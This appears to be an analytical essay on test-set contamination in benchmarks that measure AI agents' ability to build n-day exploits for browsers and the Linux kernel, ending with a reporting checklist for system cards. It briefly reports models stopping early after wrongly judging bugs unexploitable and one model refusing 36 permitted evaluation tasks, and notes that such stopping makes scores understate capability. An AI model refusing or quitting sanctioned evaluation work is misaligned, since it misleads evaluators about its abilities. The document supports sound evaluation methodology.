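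Supplying material in the prompt still doesn't reproduce the effect of learning it in training. A more direct experiment would train two models that differ only in whether they see the test material. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes controlled contamination of this kind, but only with a mathematics benchmark and models of up to 344 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. According to the paper, its results may not carry over to larger models.

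One of its findings, that long outputs disproportionately hurt the contaminated models, would be worth testing on exploits. It suggests that memory may help less with a long exploit than with a short answer. But an exploit agent can test its code after each step and correct mistakes, so it may need to remember only the plan.

### Comparing success by exposure level

A tester can sort the bugs by exposure level and compare the success rates without running new experiments. None of the three benchmark papers does this. The closest result comes from ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues found a higher success rate on human-reported V8 bugs than on ClusterFuzz bugs, but they don't give the two rates. The difference could arise because the human-reported bugs are more severe or because they are discussed more in public.

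Another possible explanation is that the PoCs differed. Those for ClusterFuzz bugs came from regression tests, which only have to check that the fix works, while a human reporter's attachment may show more of the bug's impact. Agents may therefore have had a better starting point on the human-reported bugs, even if they remembered nothing about them. The human-reported group also includes sandbox-violation bugs from a separate research project, so the two groups contain different kinds of bugs.

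To separate these explanations, a tester could compare success rates on bugs with and without public write-ups, matched by severity rating and by how informative their PoCs are. Testing a model whose training cutoff came before the write-ups would also help. If that model has the same advantage on the bugs that later received write-ups, memory of the write-ups can't be the reason.

For the kernel tasks, separate results for kernelCTF and syzbot would roughly separate tasks that have a public exploit from those that don't, because Google asks kernelCTF participants to publish their submissions. Wang and colleagues report only the combined count.

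Lee and Brumley divide the ExploitBench results by type of bug instead. Of the 18 bugs on which Mythos Preview reached code execution, six were WebAssembly type confusions, three involved V8's compilers or related features, and nine belonged to what they call the historical baseline cohort. If "historical" means these bugs are older than the rest, half of the model's successes were on the bugs that people had the most time to write about.

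The ExploitBench paper charts the results for each bug, so outsiders could do the missing analysis if they added each bug's exposure level at the model's training cutoff. KEX-bench also has a table of outcomes for every task and pairing without a PoC.

The most useful number from such an analysis would be the count of successes on bugs with no public explanation or exploit. It is a minimum for the successes that did not depend on a published solution, and it doesn't require estimating what the model remembers. The count is only as accurate as the search for public material, but readers can check and correct that search.

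### Anyday's claim about missing public exploits

Anyday Security claims in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that 80% of the working exploits built by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had no public counterpart. The company gave the model advisories and patches for hundreds of bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel, then checked the working exploits against vulnerability databases and what it describes as every public exploit repository.

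This is a vendor's claim about a service it is promoting. Anyday doesn't say how many working exploits the model built, what it counts as a working exploit, or how it matched its results to public ones. Its figure of "200+" bugs includes any that reached at least a reproducible crash, which means many may be only PoCs. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with the same model cost about $1,000 each, so Anyday may be counting much easier goals, such as exploiting one component without escaping the sandbox.

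Even if the 80% is accurate, its meaning depends on how many of the bugs Anyday tested had public exploits. Suppose Anyday tested 400 bugs and the model built 100 working exploits, 80 of them for bugs without a public exploit. If 320 of the 400 bugs had no public exploit, the success rate was 25% in both groups, with no sign that public exploits helped. If 360 had none, the success rate was 22% without a public exploit and 50% with one, which would be consistent with a large effect of public material.

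A search for exploits also misses other useful material, such as a blog post that explains every step but includes no finished code. If the company's matching was sound, Anyday's figure is therefore evidence against widespread copying of finished exploits, but it gives little indication of how much the model drew on partial solutions. Anyday offers its PoCs to verified defenders, so independent researchers might be able to check at least some of the results.

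### Should recall count towards the score?

Benchmark builders differ on whether a remembered exploit should count. ExploitGym's rules exclude copies of public exploits, but ExploitBench's and KEX-bench's rules do not.

The case for counting recall in the score is that real attackers read write-ups too. A computer missing an old patch is equally at risk whether the attacker's model learned the exploit from a blog post or worked it out itself. A test that excludes everything the model remembers about a bug may therefore underestimate the danger to unpatched systems.

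If a working exploit is already public, an attacker can download it without using a model. The model helps the attacker find the exploit, adapt it to another version and make it reliable, but a benchmark that gives credit for a remembered exploit on the original build barely measures that help. Lee and Brumley caution against reading their ExploitBench scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed, because the benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit works when the exact version is uncertain or whether it can evade security software.

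The opposing view is that a benchmark should predict performance on new bugs. Companies want to know how soon after a patch they should expect an exploit, and governments want to know what the next model might do. On this view, a score corrected for contamination should exclude memorized solutions to old bugs but still count a model's recall of techniques, which helps predict how it will perform on new ones.

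The second view seems more persuasive for most uses of these benchmarks. A remembered exploit adds the least danger where a public copy already exists, while the ability to exploit undocumented bugs could change how quickly everyone has to install patches. Still, testers who care about unpatched systems can measure that risk directly, provided they label the result separately.

| Claim | Most suitable evidence | What would weaken it |
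|---|---|---|
| The agent can help attack systems that lack old patches | Success on old bugs with web access and standard defences, compared with what attackers can do using public exploits alone | Testing only the build for which a public exploit was written |
| The agent can exploit a bug soon after its patch comes out | Offline success on bugs disclosed after the training cutoff | Uncertain cutoff or disclosure dates |
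| One model is better at exploit development than another | Results on the same bugs, all disclosed after both models' cutoffs | Different tools, attempts or time limits |
| The model didn't need a published solution | Successes on bugs with no public explanation or exploit | An incomplete search for public material |
| The model can't yet exploit this kind of target | Repeated failure despite strong tools and ample time | Refusals, early stopping or tight limits |

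Contamination strengthens the last claim. If a model fails on bugs whose solutions it may have read, it would probably also fail on similar bugs without write-ups. For example, the eight public models in ExploitBench rarely escaped the V8 sandbox, even though they had the patches and may have seen write-ups. That was good evidence of a limitation in those models and set-ups in May 2026.

Other problems can make a score too low. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug wasn't exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits without reaching a clear plateau. A score can therefore overstate what a model does without relying on memory and understate what it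 could do with more time, so subtracting an estimate of contamination doesn't give the model's true ability.

### A reporting checklist for system cards and papers

AI developers often publish security test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Developers could add information about contamination that outside testers can't get, such as when the last stage of training ended and whether the training data included a benchmark's tasks or transcripts.

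Developers document their models' cutoff dates with varying precision, if at all. Jang and colleagues found an exact day for three OpenAI models, only a month for the Claude models, and no date from the developer for Kimi K2.5. Where they had only a month, they had to leave any CVE from that month out of both the older and newer groups.

*JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting flaws in Java code, divides its test set for each model into CVEs published before and after the model's pretraining cutoff. Users are expected to report both the overall score and the score on the newer group. The audit takes 30 to 90 seconds once the data are ready. An exploit benchmark could adopt the same rule, but should use the date when anything about a bug first became public.

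For an n-day exploit score, a system card or paper should give:

1. The exact model version, its latest training date, and the dates of the tests.
2. The material the agent received, and whether it could search the web.
3. The exposure level of each bug at the training cutoff, with the date of each public item.
4. The number of successes and attempts at each exposure level, with confidence intervals.
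5. A separate result for bugs disclosed after the cutoff, even if there are only a few.
6. The results of any memorization probes, including refusals and the rate of correct guesses on newer bugs.
7. A range of clean scores under stated assumptions about how much the model remembers.
8. Any known use of the benchmark, its transcripts or the same bugs in training.

If some bugs are too sensitive to list, the developer can still publish the totals for each level and let an independent reviewer check the individual entries.

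Much of this would fit into a short paragraph for Opus 4.6 on KEX-bench: "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 15 of 45 tasks (33%, 95% confidence interval 21–48%) with one attempt at each. It had the description and patch but no PoC or web access. Only one of the 40 CVEs was published after the model's stated cutoff of May 2025, and no memorization probe was run. If the model remembered 20% of the bugs, and this helped it as much as having the PoC, its clean success rate would be about 24%."
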